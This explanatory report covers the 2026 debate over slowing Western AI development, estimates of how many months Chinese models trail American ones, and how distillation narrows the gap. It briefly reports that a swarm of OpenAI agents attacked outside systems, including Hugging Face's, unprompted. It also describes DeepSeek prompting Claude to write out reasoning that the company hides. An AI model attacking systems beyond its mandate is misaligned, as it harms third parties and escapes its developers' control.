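# The United States–China AI gap and what a unilateral Western slowdown would concede

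## Why does slowing Western AI raise the question of China?

A handful of American companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and a few Chinese companies are some months behind. During 2026 many people who work on these models, including the heads of several of the American companies, came to think that development was moving too fast to be safe and should slow down. Their main fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot stop them. But American law does not bind Chinese companies, so the usual reply to calls for a slowdown is that slowing only in the West would not remove the danger and would give the lead to developers who may take less care.

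The best-known American developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Meta. Their main Chinese rivals are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and the e-commerce group Alibaba (Qwen). The frontier means the most capable models at a given date. It can refer to publicly released models or to the stronger ones that companies keep in-house. The lag is the time between the release of an American model and that of a Chinese model of equal measured capability. People also call this gap the American lead, and sometimes measure it in capability or computing power instead of months.

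China is weakest in compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train, test and run their models. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that China "meaningfully lags only on compute", specifically on making enough AI chips at home. The US government tries to maintain this lag with export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China. For years, Chinese labs could still use American computing power remotely, through data centres in other countries. Anthropic gives this as one reason they have stayed close to the frontier, according to The Decoder. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to limit this access by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm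 Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

Chinese companies publish many of their best models with open weights, which means anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and alter them. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) reports that users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. The leading American companies mostly sell access to their models and keep the parameters private. But a developer with access can still train its own model on the stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. The Decoder reported that Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing this through thousands of fake accounts.

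### The proposals of 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing down, which they said the world lacks, but they did not call for a halt. The statement had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, saying in a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that AI development might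 at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

The signatories themselves said that competitive pressure discourages every company and every country from slowing down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do.

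In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for an actual slowdown. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, which the field calls recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of the company Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to.

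Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that somebody independent can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and as far as anyone can verify compliance.

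When campaigners asked for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. With today's models, he thinks an extra "year or two" of work on alignment (getting AI systems to act reliably as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) relays his estimate that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If each month of slowing shortened the lead by a month, which is open to dispute, the West would lose its lead before it had the time he wants. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that he told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow. He paired the call for pacing with demands for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

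On November 30, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation for companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, submit to mandatory outside testing, and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block releases and internal training. Capability thresholds would hold back any model whose safety and security had not kept up with its abilities. The newest element is what Amodei calls a speed limit. For "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", a company could not use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones, and a qualified agency could extend that period substantially. Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the passage in full.

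Anthropic itself adopted a wait of 14 days. It also postponed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, interpreted the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström, who wants the company to stop altogether, calculated that if six more generations of models separate the present from the point of no return, waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days.

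Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the September essay within hours, according to Parekh, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia dissented. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had already urged the labs to coordinate on pacing, in a September 4 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that an unchecked race was likely to produce the worst outcomes, but asked why the company winning it should help set the pace.

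House Speaker Mike Johnson made the case about China most directly. He wanted to "resist Congress jumping in and imposing some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*), and he warned on CNN that "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later he told reporters that a moratorium would lose America its edge, but that companies could regulate themselves: "If they want to slow it down, they should" (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). These positions are hard to reconcile. Amodei had not proposed a moratorium, and if all the American labs slowed down by choice, America would lose as much of its edge as if Congress had made them do it.

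President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in September, and said the same week that whoever wins AI, wins. The White House has moved somewhat since. Amodei credits it with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and with an accord that recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. But *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes to suit itself. Chinese commentators were suspicious for a different reason. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told the state-run Global Times that American firms "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

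### Four measures that go by the name of slowdown

Johnson and Amodei were partly talking past each other because "slowdown" covers measures that differ a great deal in strength.

A full pause stops the training of more capable models for some period. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, published a statement asking for something close to this. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety described it. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators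 would then seek an international deal. If the Chinese government still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

A cap on research computing limits how much compute a company may use to develop better models. The company can keep running its existing models for customers, and research continues more slowly. Lifland prefers such caps to Amodei's capability thresholds.

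A compulsory wait between model generations makes researchers work for a time without their newest and strongest model, but leaves the research budget unchanged. Assuming, generously, that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, Lifland's group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days, if the company kept to them throughout, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. These are medians of very wide distributions.

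When a company delays a model's public release, it still trains the model and may use it internally. Anthropic, for example, has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. Such a delay can protect the public from misuse, but on its own it does not stop a model from helping to build its successor. It also makes the American lead over China look smaller when public models are compared, without changing the lead in internal models.

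The length of a slowdown measure is a poor guide to its effect. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime (he thinks this is a slight underestimate). Anyone who says that "a slowdown" would make the West lose its lead therefore needs to specify which measure they mean and how long it would last.

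### The argument against slowing alone

A company that slows by itself faces a version of the same problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay, quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Congress can remedy this among American companies by binding them all at once, but no legislature has authority over both the United States and China. A unilateral slowdown here means one that binds developers in the United States and allied countries but not those in China.

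Politicians tend to compress the objection to such a slowdown into a single sentence about losing the edge. Written out, it runs:

1. The American lead over China is small.
2. A unilateral slowdown would erode that lead and, if it lasted long enough, end it.
3. China would not slow down in return.
4. A Chinese lead, or a much thinner American one, would be more dangerous than the present position, or worse in some other way.
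5. So a unilateral slowdown does harm.

Each premise can be tested separately, with different kinds of evidence. Release dates and test scores help show the size of the lead. Whether slowing would erode it depends on how much of China's progress comes from American models and how much from its own chips and researchers. Whether China would slow in return depends on politics and on what inspectors could verify. The fourth premise contains two claims that people often conflate. One is about safety, that Chinese developers would be more likely to lose control of a powerful model or let others misuse it. The other is about power, and it would hold even if Chinese developers were more careful. Anthropic relies on the power claim when it argues that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead.

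People who reject this conclusion reject different premises. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that there are other ways to hold China back. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated". Lifland accepts that the lead is short. He thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the lead allows, and concludes that the United States probably needs a deal with China.

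If all four premises are true, slowing alone has a downside, but it could still be the better choice if the extra time lowered the risk of losing control by more than the smaller lead raised other risks. To establish that a unilateral slowdown is a mistake on balance, critics must also show that it adds more danger than it removes.

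## How many months do Chinese models trail American ones?

The argument against a unilateral slowdown starts from the claim that the American lead is small. Estimates with a published method put the best publicly available Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. Looser figures range from a couple of weeks to a year. Even for the same models, estimates differ by several months, mostly because they use different tests and different rules for converting scores into time.

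### From test scores to months

The most detailed official estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests AI models. CAISI uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of marking the answers. A model can match its rivals in mathematics but fall far behind in hacking, so CAISI combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a technique psychologists developed for exams. The technique estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from right and wrong answers alone, and CAISI applies it with models in place of students.

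In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, CAISI (2026) used the simplest version of the theory. One number, θ, stands for a model's ability, and another, δ, for a task's difficulty. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of success, and the chance rises towards 1 as its ability exceeds the difficulty. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded results. CAISI did this for 35 models and 16 benchmarks together. It weighted five subject areas equally (cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and did the same for the benchmarks within each area.

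The odds of success, or the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, are e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, δ cancels, so the ratio of their odds depends only on their abilities. CAISI scales its scores so that every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, as in chess ratings. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times DeepSeek's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, its odds are 4 to 1. DeepSeek's are then 4/14, or about 0.28 to 1, which is a 22% chance of success. On an easier task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, DeepSeek would succeed about 88% of the time. The same gap in ability therefore looks large on the first task and fairly small on the second.

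To convert points into months, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date. It draws one trend line through the American frontier models and another through the Chinese ones, counting a model as frontier if it beats every earlier model from its own country. The vertical distance between the lines is the American lead in capability. The horizontal distance is the lag, the time between a Chinese model's release and the date when the American line reached the same ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro is at about the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so its lag is about eight months.

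By the same figures, the top American score rose about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 55 points a month, assuming GPT-5 scores near 800. More than half of that gain came in the eleven weeks before GPT-5.5, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from early February 2026, scored 999. An eight-month lag can therefore represent quite different gaps in ability, depending on which eight months it covers.

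CAISI's lag is backward-looking. It measures how long ago American models were as capable as Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes this from a forward-looking lag, the time Chinese models will need to reach the present American level. The forward-looking lag is a forecast and much less certain, but it is more relevant to a pause, because it estimates how long Chinese labs would take to catch up if American labs stopped today.

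### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, builds its Epoch Capabilities Index from the same family of statistics. The index uses whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, and assigns each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The difficulty is the ability at which a model would score 50%, and the slope is how sharply scores rise with ability around that point. The predicted score is σ(α(θ − δ)), where σ is the logistic function, α the slope, θ the model's ability and δ the difficulty. Because of the slope, a benchmark that hardly separates strong models from slightly weaker ones has less influence on the result. The fit can also include models that have not taken every test. On the index's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

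Epoch then calculates the lag for each day. It takes the best Chinese model so far and finds the last day on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. From 2023 to December 2025 the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which had come out in March 2023. In December 2025 the best Chinese models scored just above 145. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 146.8, more than a point higher, so the lag was about eight months.

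In a newer Epoch analysis, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. This is close to a comparison of China and the United States, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the most advanced American models are closed.

Their rule for a tie is more generous than the one-point rule. They refitted the index many times on random resamples of the test scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of them. If they had required the open model to have the higher best estimate, the average lag would have been six months. So people who quote four months and people who quote six may agree about every model and differ only in how much evidence they require before saying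 an open model has caught up.

The average gap was eight index points, with a 90% confidence interval of seven to eleven. An earlier edition, from October 2025, found a gap of about seven points, or three months. By this measure, open models had not narrowed the gap by the spring of 2026. Edwards and Emberson think their method tends to understate the gap, because open models do worse on private tests than on public ones and the leading closed labs sometimes hold back their best models.

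### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek's own technical report made V4 Pro look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's eight months came from the same model, and the choice of tests explains the difference. These are seven of the nine benchmarks that CAISI ran:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
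| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software projects | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Expert scientific reasoning | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
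| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to Opus 4.6 or ahead of it on the first four benchmarks. On the last three, none of which appears in DeepSeek's report, it trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points and GPT-5.5 by more than 30.

ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench are held-out tests, so developers cannot see the tasks in advance. Tasks from public benchmarks leak into training data, and a developer can also raise its model's score by practising on similar tasks, without making the model much better at anything else. Developers can also choose to publish only the results that favour their models. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing any results, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. CAISI's estimate of eight months is therefore much better evidence about the gap in general ability than DeepSeek's estimate of two.

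### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and said its coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cyber skills, which CAISI estimated with a separate statistical model, it matches Opus 4.6, which is about four months older than GLM-5.2. On the private PortBench benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5, so Z.ai's description was no more accurate than DeepSeek's.

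CAISI's estimate of the gap fell from eight months to six, but it changed its tests in between, so the drop does not show that Chinese models caught up by two months. The July tests leave out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had done poorly on ARC-AGI-2, and add a benchmark for writing software exploits. GLM-5.2 is better at hacking than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but on the seven non-hacking tests that both models took, their scores are within the margin of error of each other. New Chinese models also do not always improve much on earlier ones. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, was the best Chinese model to date but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

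The evidence for a narrowing gap is stronger in cyber skills, where Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has repeated the same tests over time. UK AISI found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test one skill, such as reverse engineering or cryptography. On these, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which is five months older. The higher figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack from start to finish. On a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus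 4.5, a model almost seven months older. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of the task. Still, the pattern fits CAISI's results: Chinese models are closest to the frontier on short, self-contained problems.

The newest American models in the comparison are from February 2026. In April, UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps to date, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warns that its results do not predict whether open models will make the same jumps.

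### Kimi K3

The biggest dispute began on July 16, 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model yet. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest American models on sale, at building web pages in tests by the evaluator Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published a report under the title "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a lag of six to eight months, according to Flanders-China, in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

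Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. According to scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Those models had come out between one and seven weeks before K3, so at face value the lag had almost disappeared. But 24 of the 35 benchmarks test either vision or agentic work, in which a model carries out a task with software tools. The list includes no tests of cyber skills, biology or the handling of very long documents, and hardly any serious mathematics. The results therefore support the claim that K3 was level with the American frontier in coding, but not a claim about general ability.

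K3's estimated lag depends on the index used. On the index of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, K3 ranked third in the world, and scaling01 calculated that it trailed by 1.2 to 1.6 months. Agentic work and short coding problems make up 58% of that index. On a provisional version of Epoch's index, K3 scored 155.5, between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and scaling01 calculated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Fitted trend lines gave about six months. The provisional score draws partly on benchmarks that Moonshot reported itself, so if anything it overstates K3's ability. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

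Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, also put K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He said the gap was fewer months than before, but "the months are denser now". Clark, in *Import AI 465*, noticed a brittleness that made him suspect the model had been tuned to its benchmarks. Clark co-founded Anthropic and so has a stake in the question, but the held-out results for the two earlier Chinese models make his suspicion plausible.

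Government testers examined K3 a week after its launch. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results of two cyber tests. The first, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of its own choosing on the target, whereas the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

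In the second test, The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable public American models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months, and K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench. The results still show that K3 was far behind the frontier in cyber, a field Moonshot had left out of its benchmarks.

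### The estimates side by side

More estimates appeared in the autumn of 2026, with less method behind them. A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts China three to twelve months behind, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (*美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”*, 2026). Its comparisons include models from the start of the year, such as Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put Chinese open models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware (*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the state newspaper China Daily that the gap had shrunk from two to three years to two to three months, about one generation of models (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed,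 2026) covers a forecast that chip curbs and a crackdown on distillation could instead widen the gap to as much as nine months.

| Source | Period or date | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models, on an index of many benchmarks | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Edwards and Emberson | January to May 2026 | Best open and best closed models, on the same index | 4 on average, 6 with a stricter rule |
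| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | About 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, four subject areas | About 6 overall, about 4 in cyber skills |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber skills only | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 | Kimi K3, two cyber tests | No figure; ahead of GLM-5.2, far behind the frontier |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, on two indexes | 4.4 to 5.3 (Epoch's), 1.2 to 1.6 (Artificial Analysis) |
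| Mowshowitz | July 2026 | Kimi K3, personal judgement | At least 4, median guess 6 |
| Huxiu, on the think tank's report | 2026 | Chinese and American models in general | 3 to 12 |
| China Daily, quoting Zhang | October 2026 | Chinese and American models in general, personal judgement | 2 to 3 |

No estimate with a published method is newer than the summer of 2026. The broadest measurements, which cover several subjects, put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones. Figures below four months come from indexes that emphasise coding and agentic work, or from personal judgement.

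### Why a gap of 3% is not a number of months

Many headlines express the gap as a percentage. China Daily reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. The figure fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

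Such a percentage depends heavily on which tests go into the average. In CAISI's results from May, DeepSeek V4 Pro's average score across all nine benchmarks was about 17% below GPT-5.5's. Without the abstract puzzles, PortBench and the hacking challenges, it was about 4% below. The date on which an American model first reached DeepSeek's level is the same in both calculations.

A small difference in scores also reflects a larger difference in ability near the top of a test. On CAISI's scale, a model needs about 20 extra points of ability to go from 50% to 53% on tasks of equal difficulty, but about 245 to go from 96% to 99%. At the American frontier's average pace of 55 points a month, the first gain takes less than two weeks and the second more than four months, yet either would appear in a headline as a gap of about 3%.

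Some tests can no longer distinguish between the strongest models because all of them score nearly full marks. These "saturated" tests include CAISI's three mathematics contests. On one, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview 95.0%, although Mythos Preview is far stronger on every unsaturated test. Chinese models will appear to be catching up on an index with many saturated tests, whether or not they are.

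Rankings also depend on the measure used. The Stanford report found that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top several times since early 2025. But on Epoch's index, which gives more weight to tests on which strong models still score differently, no Chinese model led at any point between 2023 and the end of 2025.

The falling percentages still have some value. If Bloomberg Intelligence used the same tests throughout, a drop from 15% to 3% within a year is a sign that Chinese models have become nearly as good at what those tests measure, which is enough for many buyers. But it is of little help to someone deciding whether the United States can safely wait three months.

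### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI's figures deserve more weight than the headlines, but its method has weaknesses, several of which could make the Chinese lag look longer than it is.

CAISI belongs to the government of one of the two competitors, and nobody outside it can rerun a private test such as PortBench. Secrecy keeps the test from leaking into training data, so this problem has no clean solution. The best check available is a second tester with different tasks. On UK AISI's 70 cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed level with Opus 4.6, matching the result of CAISI's separate cyber fit. Britain is an American ally, but its institute reached this result on its own tasks and also reported that the gap was narrowing.

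A second objection is that the eight-month figure reduces ability to a single number. DeepSeek V4 Pro is about level with Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science but far behind it in hacking and abstract reasoning, a profile that no American model ever had. The figure averages over these differences, so it depends on how much weight each subject gets. In the May results, abstract reasoning rests on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, yet counts for as much as all three mathematics contests together. CAISI's formula also has no slope parameter, so it assumes that every task is equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. Epoch's index does not make this assumption, which is one reason to consider both measures.

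Scores also depend on how testers run a model. CAISI used a standard agent program for every model, and its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'. When it gave GLM-5.2 a prompt that Z.ai had written for mathematics, the scores rose by 5% to 10%. Other models may also score higher with prompts that nobody has tried, and UK AISI acknowledges that its own setup probably underrates open models slightly. CAISI checked for plain errors by reproducing the developers' published scores on GPQA-Diamond.

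CAISI gives each model the same budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, but Chinese models' tokens are much cheaper. UK AISI paid about $85 for one full run of The Last Ones with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the same money, an attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for each attempt by Opus 4.5. Comparing models at equal cost would shorten the lag on tasks where repeated attempts help, but it would make little difference on tasks that a model cannot solve at all, such as the last stage of ExploitBench for Kimi K3.

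The straight trend lines are also a weakness. As scaling01 points out, a fitted line hides any sudden break, so a Chinese model that jumped ahead would look more ordinary than it was. Random error is a minor worry. CAISI gives DeepSeek V4 Pro's score a margin of 28 points either way, which is about two weeks at 55 points a month, whereas the choice of tests and weights can move the answer by months.

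### Models that only the labs can use

All these estimates count from release dates, but a lab's own researchers can start working with a model much earlier. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, scaling01 reports, citing the document Anthropic published with it. Anthropic launched the model on April 7 as part of a programme called Project Glasswing. The first model of similar strength on general sale, Fable 5, followed in June, 15 weeks after staff got access to Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scores about 161 on Epoch's scale and Fable 5 scores 160, according to scaling01. The version that staff had in February may have been weaker than the one Anthropic launched, which would make the true delay somewhat shorter.

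Counting models from when they enter internal use, rather than from public release, can widen the estimated gap. The forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* compares Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, with Opus 4.6, from February, and finds a gap of less than two months between public models. Including Mythos, in internal use since February, raises the estimate to about six months. The author assumes that Moonshot released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it, which nobody outside Moonshot can check. If Chinese labs also hold back finished models, counting internal use adds less to the gap.

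By extending the trends of individual labs, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview around December 23, 2026, and Z.ai around December 31, nearly nine months after the model's April launch. The trend for Chinese frontier models as a whole puts the date at March 2027, eleven months after launch. Counting from February instead would add six weeks to each lag. These forward-looking lags are roughly twice the backward-looking lag for Kimi K3, because Mythos Preview was such a large improvement over earlier American models.

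In July, scaling01 suspected that much of the apparent catch-up came from American labs holding back their strongest models, partly because the legal position of new releases was unclear. American labs also do longer safety testing before a release, which alone might make the true gap a month longer than it appears. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier used outside data to put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, but that figure also leaves out unreleased models.

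If other American models spent as long in internal use as Mythos Preview did, and Chinese labs released theirs immediately, a public lag of four to eight months would mean an internal lag of roughly seven to eleven. Amodei puts the usual American lead at six to twelve months at most, and this estimate falls within that range. Both assumptions raise the estimate, so the internal lead is probably somewhat smaller. Only the labs have the dates needed to settle it.

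## How do distillation and open-weight releases narrow the gap?

Chinese labs have stayed within months of the American frontier with far less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as two leading Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Chinese labs have kept up partly because they do not have to discover everything themselves. They train on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation, and because they publish many of their own models' weights, each lab can also build on the others' advances.

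### How distillation works

Researchers use the word in two senses. In the original one, from a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, a "student" model learns to reproduce a "teacher" model's probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability. Training adjusts the student to minimise

L = −Σ p_T(v) log p_S(v)

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the teacher gives 70% to one word and 25% to another, the student learns both numbers, and so learns that the second word was also a reasonable choice.

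Customers of Claude or ChatGPT normally see only the model's chosen words. A student trained on such text minimises −log p_S(y), where y is the chosen token, so it learns less from each example than it would from the model's full probabilities. American officials and companies mean this looser practice when they accuse Chinese labs of distillation. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the Olmo open models, describes it in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* as a kind of synthetic data. He considers synthetic data arguably the most useful tool for improving models from day to day.

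A lab starts by assembling prompts for the teacher. This is often the hardest part, especially when each task needs a software environment where the student can practise later, according to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. The lab then collects the teacher's answers and, if it can, the reasoning behind them. American companies now hide most of this reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

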